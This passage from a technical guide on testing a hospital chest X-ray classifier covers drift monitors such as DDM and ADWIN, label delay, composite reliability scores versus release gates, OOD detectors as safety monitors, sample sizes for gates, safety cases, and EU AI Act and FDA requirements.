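They expect such changes to be rarer for images, because people usually label an image using only what it shows. This is somewhat reassuring for the X-ray team if radiologists determine the correct label by looking at the X-ray. If the label instead comes from a laboratory test, it may depend on things the X-ray does not show, such as which infection is circulating, and P(Y|X) can change even if the labelling criterion stays the same.

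### Errors that grow with the age of a model

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, studied how error changes with a model's age, the time since it was last trained. They tested four standard kinds of model on each of 32 datasets, for 128 model-dataset pairs. The models predicted quantities such as flight delays, waiting times, temperatures and share prices, so these results are about regression, not classification.

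They ran 20,000 simulated releases. Each one picked a random release date and age, trained a model on the year before release, and tested it on data from the chosen age. The outcome was

relative error = mean squared error at that age / mean squared error at release

A relative error of 2 means the average squared difference between prediction and truth has doubled. Vela and colleagues plotted the median relative error at each age, with the 25th and 75th percentiles.

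Performance got worse with age in 91% of the 128 pairs. That percentage depends heavily on airports and share prices, which supplied 26 of the 32 datasets. The patterns of decline are more useful to a team planning a retest. Some errors grew slowly, while others stayed low for a long time and then rose abruptly. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for about a year before its error shot up, while a linear model's error hardly changed. In other cases, the median error stayed low but the gap between good and bad outcomes widened.

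Vela and colleagues' comparison of models shows that the same drift can ruin one model and barely affect another, so a team should backtest the kind of model it plans to release. They also conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift and that its causes lie in the models, but their evidence does not show this. A fixed model's expected error depends only on the model and on P(X,Y), so it cannot change unless P(X,Y) does. The researchers chose datasets without abrupt changes in the quantity to be predicted, but the inputs or their relation to that quantity could still have changed.

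The errors of some models also rose and fell once a year, even where the data showed no obvious seasons. The errors of a neural network trained on three months of weather data had a stronger yearly cycle and higher peaks than those of one trained on a full year.

### Features whose meaning may change

One of the models predicted how long patients would wait for an examination. Vela and colleagues retrained it on a moving three-month window and recorded how much each feature contributed. The effect of a patient's age or sex could be positive, negative or close to zero, depending on the dates of the training data. A ranking of important features from a single period can therefore be out of date by the time the model is in use.

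The X-ray team can use an attribution test to measure how much a possible revision would matter. The team removes the small faint patches from images that the classifier labels "pneumonia" and counts how many labels change. If 60 of 1,000 labels change, the classifier's labels for those 60 images depend on a feature whose meaning the radiologists decide. A revision that relabelled exactly those images could lower accuracy by up to 6 points. The test does not show whether such a revision will happen, so the team should ask the radiologists which criteria are under discussion and first test the features those criteria involve.

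A classifier might also learn a shortcut, such as treating a portable scanner's marker as a sign of severe illness. If the hospital starts using portable scanners for routine images, the marker is no longer a reliable sign of severity, even though each patient's correct diagnosis is the same. A backtest on data from before that change would not reveal the risk, but inserting the marker into other images would.

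### Monitoring errors after release

Once the classifier is in use, the team can compare its labels with confirmed diagnoses as they arrive. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which dates from 2004, was the first such monitor with separate warning and drift levels, according to *Automatic Learning to Detect Concept Drift* (2021). After t labelled images, it computes the error rate p and its standard error s:

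s = √(p(1 − p) / t)

DDM remembers the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest. *Reservoir of Diverse Adaptive Learners and Stacking Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Methods* (2017) gives the rules:

warning if p + s ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min

drift if p + s ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min

The rules assume that the error rate stays level or falls as long as nothing changes. Suppose the classifier has made 50 errors on 1,000 labelled images, and p + s is at its lowest at that point. Then p_min is 0.05 and s_min is 0.0069, so the warning level is 0.064 and the drift level is 0.071. If the hospital now adopts the revised criterion and the error rate on new images rises to 11%, DDM gives a warning after about 130 more labelled images on average, and reports drift after about 300.

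If the criterion changes after 10,000 labelled images instead of 1,000, DDM needs about 780 more to detect drift, because it averages the new errors over a much longer record of good performance. *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) describes this weakness and notes that ADWIN (adaptive windowing) can react faster to sudden changes.

ADWIN keeps a window of recent results and adjusts its size automatically. It compares the average error in an older part of the window with that in a newer part, and reports drift if the two differ by more than a threshold. Suppose the older part has 10 errors in 200 images and the newer part has 22 in 200. The difference of 6 points is about 2.2 standard errors, which would be significant in a single test but is weak evidence for a monitor that compares many such pairs.

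Another variant, the Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM), measures the distance between errors. At an error rate of 5%, errors are 20 images apart on average, and at 11% they are about nine apart. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) explains that this makes EDDM better at detecting slow changes but less sensitive to sudden ones.

Repeated checking also produces false alarms. In *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) simulated running a test with a 5% false alarm rate 81 times on a growing sample in which nothing had changed. The chance of at least one false alarm was about 23%. With 81 independent samples, it would be about 98%. They recommend a procedure whose threshold rises as data accumulate, which keeps the risk of a false alarm at each step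 constant as long as no alarm has occurred.

Users of such a procedure choose the average number of observations between false alarms. If the hospital labels 20 images a day, one false alarm per 100 labels means one every five days, and one per 5,000 means one every 250 days. Ackerman and colleagues monitor confidence scores on unlabelled data, which cannot reveal concept drift on their own, but the team could apply the same method to a record of whether each prediction was correct.

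### Label delay

DDM's 300 labels can take a long time to arrive. Suppose the classifier processes 200 X-rays a day, the hospital confirms the diagnosis of 20 of them, and each confirmation takes 30 days. DDM then detects the drift after about 15 + 30 = 45 days. By that time the classifier has processed 9,000 images under the revised criterion and made about 540 more errors than it would have under the old one. Confirming 60 diagnoses a day would shorten the wait by only 10 days.

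Faster substitutes for a confirmed diagnosis, such as billing codes, could shorten the 30-day delay, but they may still follow the old criterion after the radiologists have changed theirs. The labels can also be biased if the hospital confirms diagnoses only for images sent to radiologists because of their detection scores. Most of the 60 relabelled images would be missed because they resemble the training images.

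### The case for statistically valid monitoring

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that hospitals should replace occasional manual reviews with formal tests whose error rates are known in advance. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had plans for monitoring after release.

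They propose separate tests for separate questions:

| Question | What the test compares | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Have the inputs changed? | P(X) before and after release | No |
| Has the relation to the labels changed? | P(X,Y) before and after release | Yes |
| Has accuracy fallen too far? | The drop in accuracy and a tolerance τ | Yes |
| Have errors moved to other kinds of patient? | Inputs together with whether each prediction was right | Yes |

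Comparing P(X,Y) identifies concept drift only if P(X) has stayed the same, as Dolin and colleagues acknowledge, because a change in P(X), such as one caused by a new scanner, would also change P(X,Y). The accuracy test does not have this problem, because it tests for a drop in accuracy from any cause. It assumes that the drop is no larger than τ and raises an alarm only if the data contradict this.

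With fewer labels, the test is therefore less likely to raise an alarm. Suppose accuracy was 95% on 1,000 images before release and has fallen to 89%, and the allowed drop, τ, is 3 points. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the test detects the drop only about 36% of the time with 200 new labels, 61% with 500 and 80% with 1,000. A hospital that treats the absence of an alarm as proof of safety has an incentive to collect few labels. The non-inferiority test in the suitability filter instead requires evidence that accuracy has not fallen by more than an allowed margin. The team could use that kind of test with real labels.

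Dolin and colleagues compare their proposal with three alternatives. Continual learning, which keeps updating the model, needs frequent labels and makes it hard to trace which version made a decision. Bayesian change-point detection depends on well-chosen prior probabilities. Methods based on conformal prediction, which return sets of plausible labels, do not separate covariate shift from concept drift. Dolin and colleagues favour hypothesis tests partly because these use labels efficiently, giving label-free tests as an example. That advantage disappears for concept drift, because label-free tests cannot detect it when P(X) is fixed. Dolin and colleagues list scarce labels and detecting slow drift as open problems.

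Known error rates also apply only to the planned number of tests. If a hospital runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate every month on independent samples, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

### Setting the first retest date

When monitoring starts, the team has no labels from after release, so it can use backtests to decide when to make the first check. A backtest shows how long earlier versions of the classifier stayed accurate. Suppose the team will accept an accuracy loss of at most 3 points and has run five backtests on its archive. Each result in the table is the loss of accuracy since training, measured on enough images for a margin of error of about 1 point.

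| Training data end | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| June 2022 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| December 2022 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| June 2023 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| December 2023 | 0.2 | 6.3 | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| Backtests within 3 points | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

All five versions stayed within the limit for three months, so the team should have its first retest result by day 90. If it needs 500 labelled images, collects 20 a day and waits 30 days for each diagnosis, the retest takes 55 days. So collection has to start by day 35.

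The bottom row resembles a measure that Vela and colleagues use, the probability that a model's error stays below twice its initial level at a given age. Five backtests give only a rough estimate of this probability. Even if they were independent, five successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%. Backtests that share data are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

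The table also helps to separate slow ageing from sudden drift. The first loss above 6 points comes in months 10–12 for the June 2023 version and months 4–6 for the December 2023 version. Both periods are April to June 2024, which suggests that something happened then, such as a change to a criterion. Apart from that event, the first loss above 3 points comes in months 7–9. If the radiologists agree to announce every revision in advance, the team could reasonably retest after six months, and immediately whenever a criterion changes.

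This works only if the archive keeps the labels that radiologists gave at the time. If someone has since relabelled all the old images under the current criterion, every backtest uses that criterion throughout, and the losses from April 2024 disappear from the table.

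## Combining the checks into a release decision

The X-ray team now has to turn its results on accuracy, calibration, detection, attribution and drift into one decision. It can average them into a single score or set a gate for each test, a minimum that the classifier must meet regardless of its other results.

### One score for five properties

In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) averaged five properties of a classifier into a "holistic reliability" score. In the formulas below, p_ID is accuracy on held-out in-distribution (ID) images, p_new is accuracy under one set of new conditions, and p_attack is accuracy after an attacker slightly alters the pixels to cause mistakes. The measurements are hypothetical.

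| Property | Formula | Measurements | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | p_ID | 0.915 | 0.915 |
| Robustness to new conditions | Average of p_new / p_ID | 0.85 and 0.80 | 0.902 |
| Robustness to attack | p_attack / p_ID | 0.45 | 0.492 |
| Calibration | 1 − (average ECE / 0.5) | ECEs of 0.07, 0.10 and 0.13 | 0.800 |
| OOD detection | Average AUROC of four detection scores | 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86 | 0.830 |

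With equal weights, the overall score is 0.788. The average ECE covers the ID images and each set of new conditions. A two-class classifier that is always completely confident but right only half the time has an ECE of 0.5. The four detection scores are maximum softmax probability, maximum logit, energy and ODIN.

Because robustness is a ratio, a worse classifier can get a higher overall score. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate at the old hospitals and 60% accurate at a new one. Its accuracy and robustness scores are 0.90 and 0.67, which add up to 1.57. If its accuracy at the old hospitals dropped to 60%, the scores would be 0.60 and 1.00, for a total of 1.60. The scales also differ. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, so it still adds 0.1 to the overall score.

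Corso and colleagues applied the score to three WILDS datasets (wildlife photographs, satellite images and tissue slides). They used 234 published models and trained 287 more. For new conditions, they took two real changes from each dataset and added mild synthetic corruptions. The OOD images came from the other tasks, a collection of cell images and random noise. A detector for wildlife photographs therefore had to pick out tissue slides and satellite images, so the study provides little evidence about near-OOD inputs.

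They then measured how closely each pair of properties was related. To stop differences between training methods from creating a correlation, they sorted the models into seven groups by method and subtracted each group's mean. Most of the R² values were below 0.2, so one property usually accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in another. There were some exceptions:

- Models that were more robust to new conditions were also better calibrated on all three tasks, mainly because of models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks.
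- Higher ID accuracy went with slightly lower robustness to attack.
- On the satellite images, detection was related to several other properties.
- On the tissue slides, ID accuracy was related to calibration.

Corso and colleagues attribute the weak relations to underspecification, and conclude that a property could turn out to be anything if a team does not measure it. That seems right, but their method also removed some of the relations, because dividing by ID accuracy takes out much of the link between accuracy on old and new data. Their plots for the wildlife and satellite images clearly showed that link.

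Some training methods improved several properties at once. The best ensemble beat the best ordinary model by an average of 0.12 in overall score, although ensembles did not improve detection. The best models trained with altered images and the best fine-tuned models gained about 0.08. Training on attacked images was the only method that consistently made models much more robust to attack, but on the wildlife photographs it always reduced ID accuracy and robustness to new conditions.

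Corso and colleagues acknowledge that the score leaves out fairness, privacy and interpretability. It therefore contains no attribution test, so a network that relies on hospital markers could score well if those markers still predicted the label in every test condition. They also caution that the correlations may differ for models that perform better or worse, that they could not tune every method fully, and that they tested only three tasks. They set no pass marks because acceptable failure rates depend on the use. In aviation, the limit can be as low as one failure in a billion hours, while in medicine much higher rates are sometimes accepted because the alternative is also risky.

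### Later comparisons of many properties

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later study, though not a replication. It measured nine properties of 326 ImageNet models and found that most of them improved together. Calibration was the main exception, with no significant relation to most other properties. The results probably differ from those of Corso and colleagues because *Beyond Accuracy* compared models across training methods, while Corso and colleagues had subtracted the differences between methods. Those differences include training-set size, and larger training sets improve many properties at once.

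Hesse and colleagues left out OOD detection because the result depends on which detection score a team adds to the network. But they included something close to an attribution test, in which they replaced the background of each photograph with one from another class and measured how far accuracy fell. Models that kept their accuracy in this test also did better on nearly everything else except calibration.

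Their overall score, QUBA, puts the properties on a common scale before averaging them:

standardised result = (result − average over models) / standard deviation over models

This fixes the problem of unequal scales, but a good result on one check can still hide a bad result on another. ResNet-50 ranks 214th, even though its calibration error of 0.0021 is lower than that of any of the five top-ranked models. The second-ranked model has an error of 0.0130. That difference would matter to a hospital that uses confidence to decide which images to refer, but the ranking doesn't show it.

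*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar problem with detection in networks trained on partly wrong labels. On CIFAR-100 with a label noise rate of 0.5, several training methods reached almost the same accuracy, but their AUROCs differed widely for both near-OOD and far-OOD images. The most accurate method was often not the best for detection.

### Averages and gates

Suppose the X-ray team has two candidate models:

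| Test | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Robustness to new conditions | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Calibration | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| OOD detection (AUROC) | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.868 | 0.860 |
| Lowest result | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Gate of 0.80 on detection | Fails | Passes |

P has the better average, although its detector is only slightly better than guessing. P's high accuracy on chest X-rays doesn't help when the detector lets a knee X-ray through.

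The team could give detection more weight. Q moves ahead once the weight on detection rises from 25% to more than about 27.5%, but few teams could justify choosing between weights that close. Changing the weights also doesn't stop strong results on other tests from making up for weak detection. With a weight of 30% on detection, a model with perfect results on the other three tests and 0.60 on detection would beat Q by 0.880 to 0.857.

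Using the lowest result instead of the average prevents strong results from hiding a weak one. *The ML Test Score*, a checklist that Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google published in 2017, does this. It lists 28 tests in four sections: data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest section total, so a team with totals of 6, 5, 5.5 and 1 scores 1, although its average is 4.4. The checklist measures how thoroughly a team tests, so a high score doesn't mean that the classifier is good.

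If a gate sets a minimum score of 0.80, a detector at 0.799 fails and one at 0.801 passes, although no hospital could notice the difference. Gates also don't rank the models that pass. The team can use them first to remove unacceptable models, then choose among the rest by expected cost. It still has to justify each minimum, and it must base the detector's minimum on how the whole system performs.

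### Testing the classifier and detector together

A deployed system either labels an image or refers it. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) defines a test of this decision that mixes ID and OOD inputs in a stated proportion. The system can refer an input because it is hard to label or because it is OOD. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) adds a setting for how much weight each reason gets.

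Suppose the team tests the X-ray system on 1,000 ID and 100 OOD images:

| | Labelled correctly | Labelled wrongly | Referred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 912 | 38 | 50 | 1,000 |
| OOD | 0 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 912 | 58 | 130 | 1,100 |

Separate reports would show that the classifier is right on 96.0% of the ID images it labels and that the detector catches 80% of OOD images. But the system labels 970 images, including the OOD images the detector missed, and is right on 912 of them, or 94.0%. If there were only 10 OOD images and the detector missed two, accuracy would be 95.8%.

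The team can use this calculation to set a gate. If the hospital requires 95% of automatic labels to be right, the system can label at most 912 / 0.95 = 960 images. No more than 10 OOD images can get through, so the detector must catch at least 90 of the 100. If only 10 OOD images arrive for every 1,000 ID ones, the system would meet the 95% requirement even if the detector caught none of them. An overall requirement therefore can't protect a rare group such as newborns, so the hospital needs a separate gate for any kind of image where a missed referral could cause serious harm.

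Now suppose the classifier would have labelled 28 of the 50 referred ID images correctly. Without the detector, it would be right on 940 ID images and wrong on 60, plus all 100 OOD images. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for comparing a system with and without its monitor. If every wrong label does equal harm, they are:

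| Measure | Meaning here | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | Wrong labels prevented | (160 − 58) / 1,100 | 0.093 |
| Residual hazard | Wrong labels that remain | 58 / 1,100 | 0.053 |
| Availability cost | Correct labels lost to referral | 28 / 1,100 | 0.025 |

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the classifier alone, 160 / 1,100. The measures can also weight errors differently, so a newborn labelled "normal" could count ten times as much as a mislabelled knee. They can include harm from the referral itself, which ordinary risk-coverage measures leave out. For example, if referred images wait until morning, referral may harm a patient with a collapsed lung.

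*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes tests that replay the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor. A hospital could run a week of archived images through its system twice, once with the detector on and once with it off, and compare the diagnoses and waiting times.

Even a perfect OOD detector would miss the classifier's errors on ID images. In the example, it would refer all 100 OOD images and no ID images, leaving 60 wrong labels. The imperfect detector leaves 58, because it also refers some ID images that the classifier would get wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, simulated perfect detectors in 54 settings, using 27 OOD datasets and two network designs. When the OOD images came from unknown classes, the median detector caught fewer than 93% of the classifier's errors.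 It caught a smaller share when the images showed known classes with changed brightness, blur or pixelation, and also rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

In one study, a monitor learned what familiar images look like from the classifier's training set. First removing the training images that the classifier mislabels raised the share of errors the monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

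### How many images a gate needs

Suppose a gate requires that inserting hospital A's marker changes fewer than 1% of labels. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no changes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no changes in 300 trials, the limit is about 1%. If the team wants to allow some failures, it needs more images:

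| Failures allowed | Images needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The team has to choose the row before the test. If it starts with 299 images, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473, it has given the classifier two chances to pass, so the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

Testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of running one system.

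The images must also be independent. Three X-rays from each of 100 patients give less information than 300 X-rays from different patients, because a marker that changes the label of one image will often change the labels of the same patient's other images. A common approximation for the equivalent number of independent images is the total number divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per patient and ρ is the correlation between their results. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 images are equivalent to about 150 independent ones, and the upper limit doubles to 2%.

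A result that only just meets the required minimum is weak evidence that the detector is good enough. Suppose the detector must flag at least 80% of newborns' X-rays and the team tests it on 100. A detector with a true rate of 78% would flag 80 or more roughly a third of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is above 80%, the team needs the detector to flag at least 87. But a detector with a true rate of 85% would reach 87 only about 35% of the time, so the team would usually reject a detector that was good enough. With 400 images, the detector would need to flag at least 334, and one with a true rate of 85% would pass about 82% of the time.

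Extra gates make it harder for a good classifier to pass. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of six independent gates, it has a 53% chance of passing all six. A classifier that falls short on any requirement has at most a 5% chance of passing that requirement's gate, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing them all, however many gates there are.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that a version will pass when it should fail. If the team tests 20 versions on new samples and each has a 5% chance of passing wrongly, the chance that at least one does is 64%.

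### An order of tests for the X-ray classifier

*Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, recommends checking the data first, then the training and then the test results. The procedure below starts the same way. Its limits are examples, and the team should write down its own before seeing any results.

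| Step | What the team tests | Example gate | If the result is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Labels, and overlap between training and test patients | No shared patients, and at most 2% wrong labels | Correct the data and train again |
| 2 | Held-out accuracy and calibration | 90% accuracy, and ECE of at most 0.03 | Retrain, or recalibrate if only the ECE fails |
| 3 | Effect of inserting or replacing markers, tokens and contrast | At most 1% of labels change | Remove or balance the feature and retrain |
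| 4 | Accuracy on whole hospitals held out of training | 85% at each | Collect more varied images and retrain, or delay |
| 5 | Unlabelled images from the fourth hospital | None | Label more images from any group that looks different |
| 6 | Random labelled sample from the fourth hospital | 85% overall, and 80% in each important group | Restrict use, retrain or delay |
| 7 | Classifier and detector together, at a fixed threshold | 95% of automatic labels right, 80% of each OOD set caught, and at most 15% of images referred | Refer more kinds of image automatically, change the detector or delay |
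| 8 | Backtests on dated labels | Loss of at most 3 points before the first retest | Retest sooner |

The first four steps need no images from the fourth hospital, so the team can reject a weak classifier before it asks the radiologists there to label anything. Their labels are the scarcest resource in the procedure, and the team cannot reuse any that set the detection threshold in steps 6 and 7. Step 5 has no gate because unlabelled images cannot show whether accuracy has dropped.

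**Retraining** makes sense if the team knows what to change, such as a marker that identifies the hospital. The retrained network must go through steps 2 to 7 again, because underspecification means it may have lost a strength the old one had. Hodge and colleagues say that independent testers should verify a model in a safety-critical system, using data that its developers could not access during training. If the model fails, the developers go back to collect more data or redefine what the model has to do.

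Restricting the classifier's use can solve a problem that affects one group. If the classifier performs worse on images from portable scanners, as in the earlier example, the hospital could send all of those images to a radiologist. Accuracy on the images that the classifier still labels would rise from 91.5% to 93%, and the radiologists would have to read 5 more of every 100 images.

**Referral** works best when a simple rule can identify the images to refer. The patient's date of birth, if recorded correctly, should identify newborns more reliably than any detection score. The detector is then a backup for files where the date is wrong. For unfamiliar findings in adults, there may be no such rule, in which case the team has to rely on the detector.

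The team should delay release if a problem has no remedy yet, or if the sample is too small to show whether the classifier passes. An inconclusive result should count as a failure until the team has more labels.

### When the results conflict

Checks that seem to conflict often measure different things. A two-sample test may show that the fourth hospital's images are different while the labelled sample shows an accuracy of 92%. Both results can be correct, and the classifier passes the accuracy gate. If a label-free method estimates an accuracy of 84%, the team should trust the labelled sample, provided it is random and large enough, because the estimate is only a substitute for those labels.

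A high score at the first three hospitals does not make up for a low score at the fourth. Before retraining the classifier, the team should have a second group of radiologists read the images it got wrong. If the fourth hospital uses a different criterion for pneumonia, the classifier may be consistently applying the criterion used at the first three. In that case, relabelling images from those three hospitals might help, but adding more with the old labels would not.

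The decision is harder if inserting hospital A's marker changes 15% of labels but the classifier is 92% accurate at the fourth hospital. That accuracy may be real, because nobody there uses A's marker. The risk depends on whether the marker could reach the fourth hospital, for example on earlier X-rays of patients who transfer from A. If it could, the team should either retrain the classifier or cover the marker before the image reaches it and repeat the accuracy test with the marker covered. If it couldn't, the team might release the classifier and record that it failed the insertion test, which the accuracy figure doesn't offset.

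The detector's and classifier's results can also conflict. If the detector flags 30% of images from the new scanner and the classifier labels nearly all of them correctly, the flags add review work but prevent few errors. The team can use the new scanner's images to choose a new threshold, but it then has to measure again how many knee and newborn images the detector misses.

In the opposite case, the detector has an AUROC of 0.95 but the system still gives too many wrong labels. The errors are probably on familiar-looking images, so a better OOD score would not help much. The team could add a confidence threshold or improve the classifier.

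### Safety cases

The people who approve the release may not have run any of the tests. Hodge and colleagues describe the most common way to present the evidence to them, a safety case, which is a documented argument from test results to the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The team first works out how the whole system could harm someone, then what each component must do to prevent it. A person must approve the safety case before release, and the team must keep it up to date for as long as the system is in use.

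For the X-ray classifier, part of it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier is accurate enough on adult chest X-rays at the fourth hospital | Random labelled sample | Patients, scanners and diagnostic criteria stay the same |
| Images it cannot label reach a radiologist | Detection tests on knees, newborns and rare findings | The unfamiliar images in use resemble those in the test |
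| Diagnoses do not depend on hospital markers | Insertion tests | No other feature identifies the hospital |
| The hospital will notice a loss of accuracy in time | Backtests and a retest plan | Confirmed diagnoses keep arriving and follow the current criterion |

The last column makes the safety case more useful than a list of passed tests. If radiologists revise the criterion for pneumonia, the first claim no longer has support, even though the test results have not changed. The hospital can decide in advance how to respond, for example by referring every possible pneumonia case until the team has retested the classifier.

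Adel and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it meets the user's needs. A classifier could pass every test in the table and still fail validation if doctors need it to find collapsed lungs and it labels them only as "other finding". Outside testers may catch such a mistake more easily than the team that wrote the specification. Explanations are harder to verify or validate, since two clinicians can disagree about whether the same explanation is convincing.

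Aviation researchers are starting to add attribution to these arguments. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks in its guidance for monitoring of a system's inputs, outputs and internal representation of the situation, but there is no established method for monitoring the internal representation. The paper proposes checking whether the internal features that the network's output normally relies on are present, and discarding the prediction if they are missing. A similar check on the X-ray classifier could refer an image that the classifier labels "pneumonia" when none of the features for hazy lungs are active. It would not catch a hazy lung that the classifier recognised but diagnosed wrongly.

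The paper calls inputs that fail this check "out of model scope". Both *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) and Guérin and colleagues use the phrase for any input on which the model is not accurate. A safety case that uses the phrase should therefore state which meaning applies.

### Requirements in the European Union and the United States

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, which would normally include software that diagnoses disease from X-rays. Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in its surroundings. Backup plans can help, and could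 presumably include referral to a radiologist.

Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and requires no particular detection score or attribution test. Its cybersecurity rules mention inputs designed to make a model fail. The procedure above has no test for these, so a team that needs to comply should probably add one, as Corso and colleagues did.

These requirements do not apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the dates for high-risk systems. Systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit and education must comply from 2 December 2027, and those in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028. A system on the market before its date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although a separate rule applies to systems meant for public authorities.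 A hospital that buys a classifier in 2027 should therefore ask how its supplier will treat later redesigns.

More detailed requirements may come from technical standards, which a European committee is still preparing. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that once the EU has published them in its Official Journal, a provider that follows them will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal duties. The new dates do not depend on when the standards appear. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) describes a provisional agreement of May 2026 to limit the Act's requirements for medical devices where medical device law already covers similar ground. Later legislation would set the details.

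In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews such software as a medical device, and its guidance is not binding. Draft guidance from January 2025 covers testing and monitoring throughout a device's life, including how well it works for different groups of patients. Final guidance from December 2024 covers changes after release. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For the X-ray classifier, the plan could cover retraining on images from each new hospital and list the gates that every retrained version has to pass.
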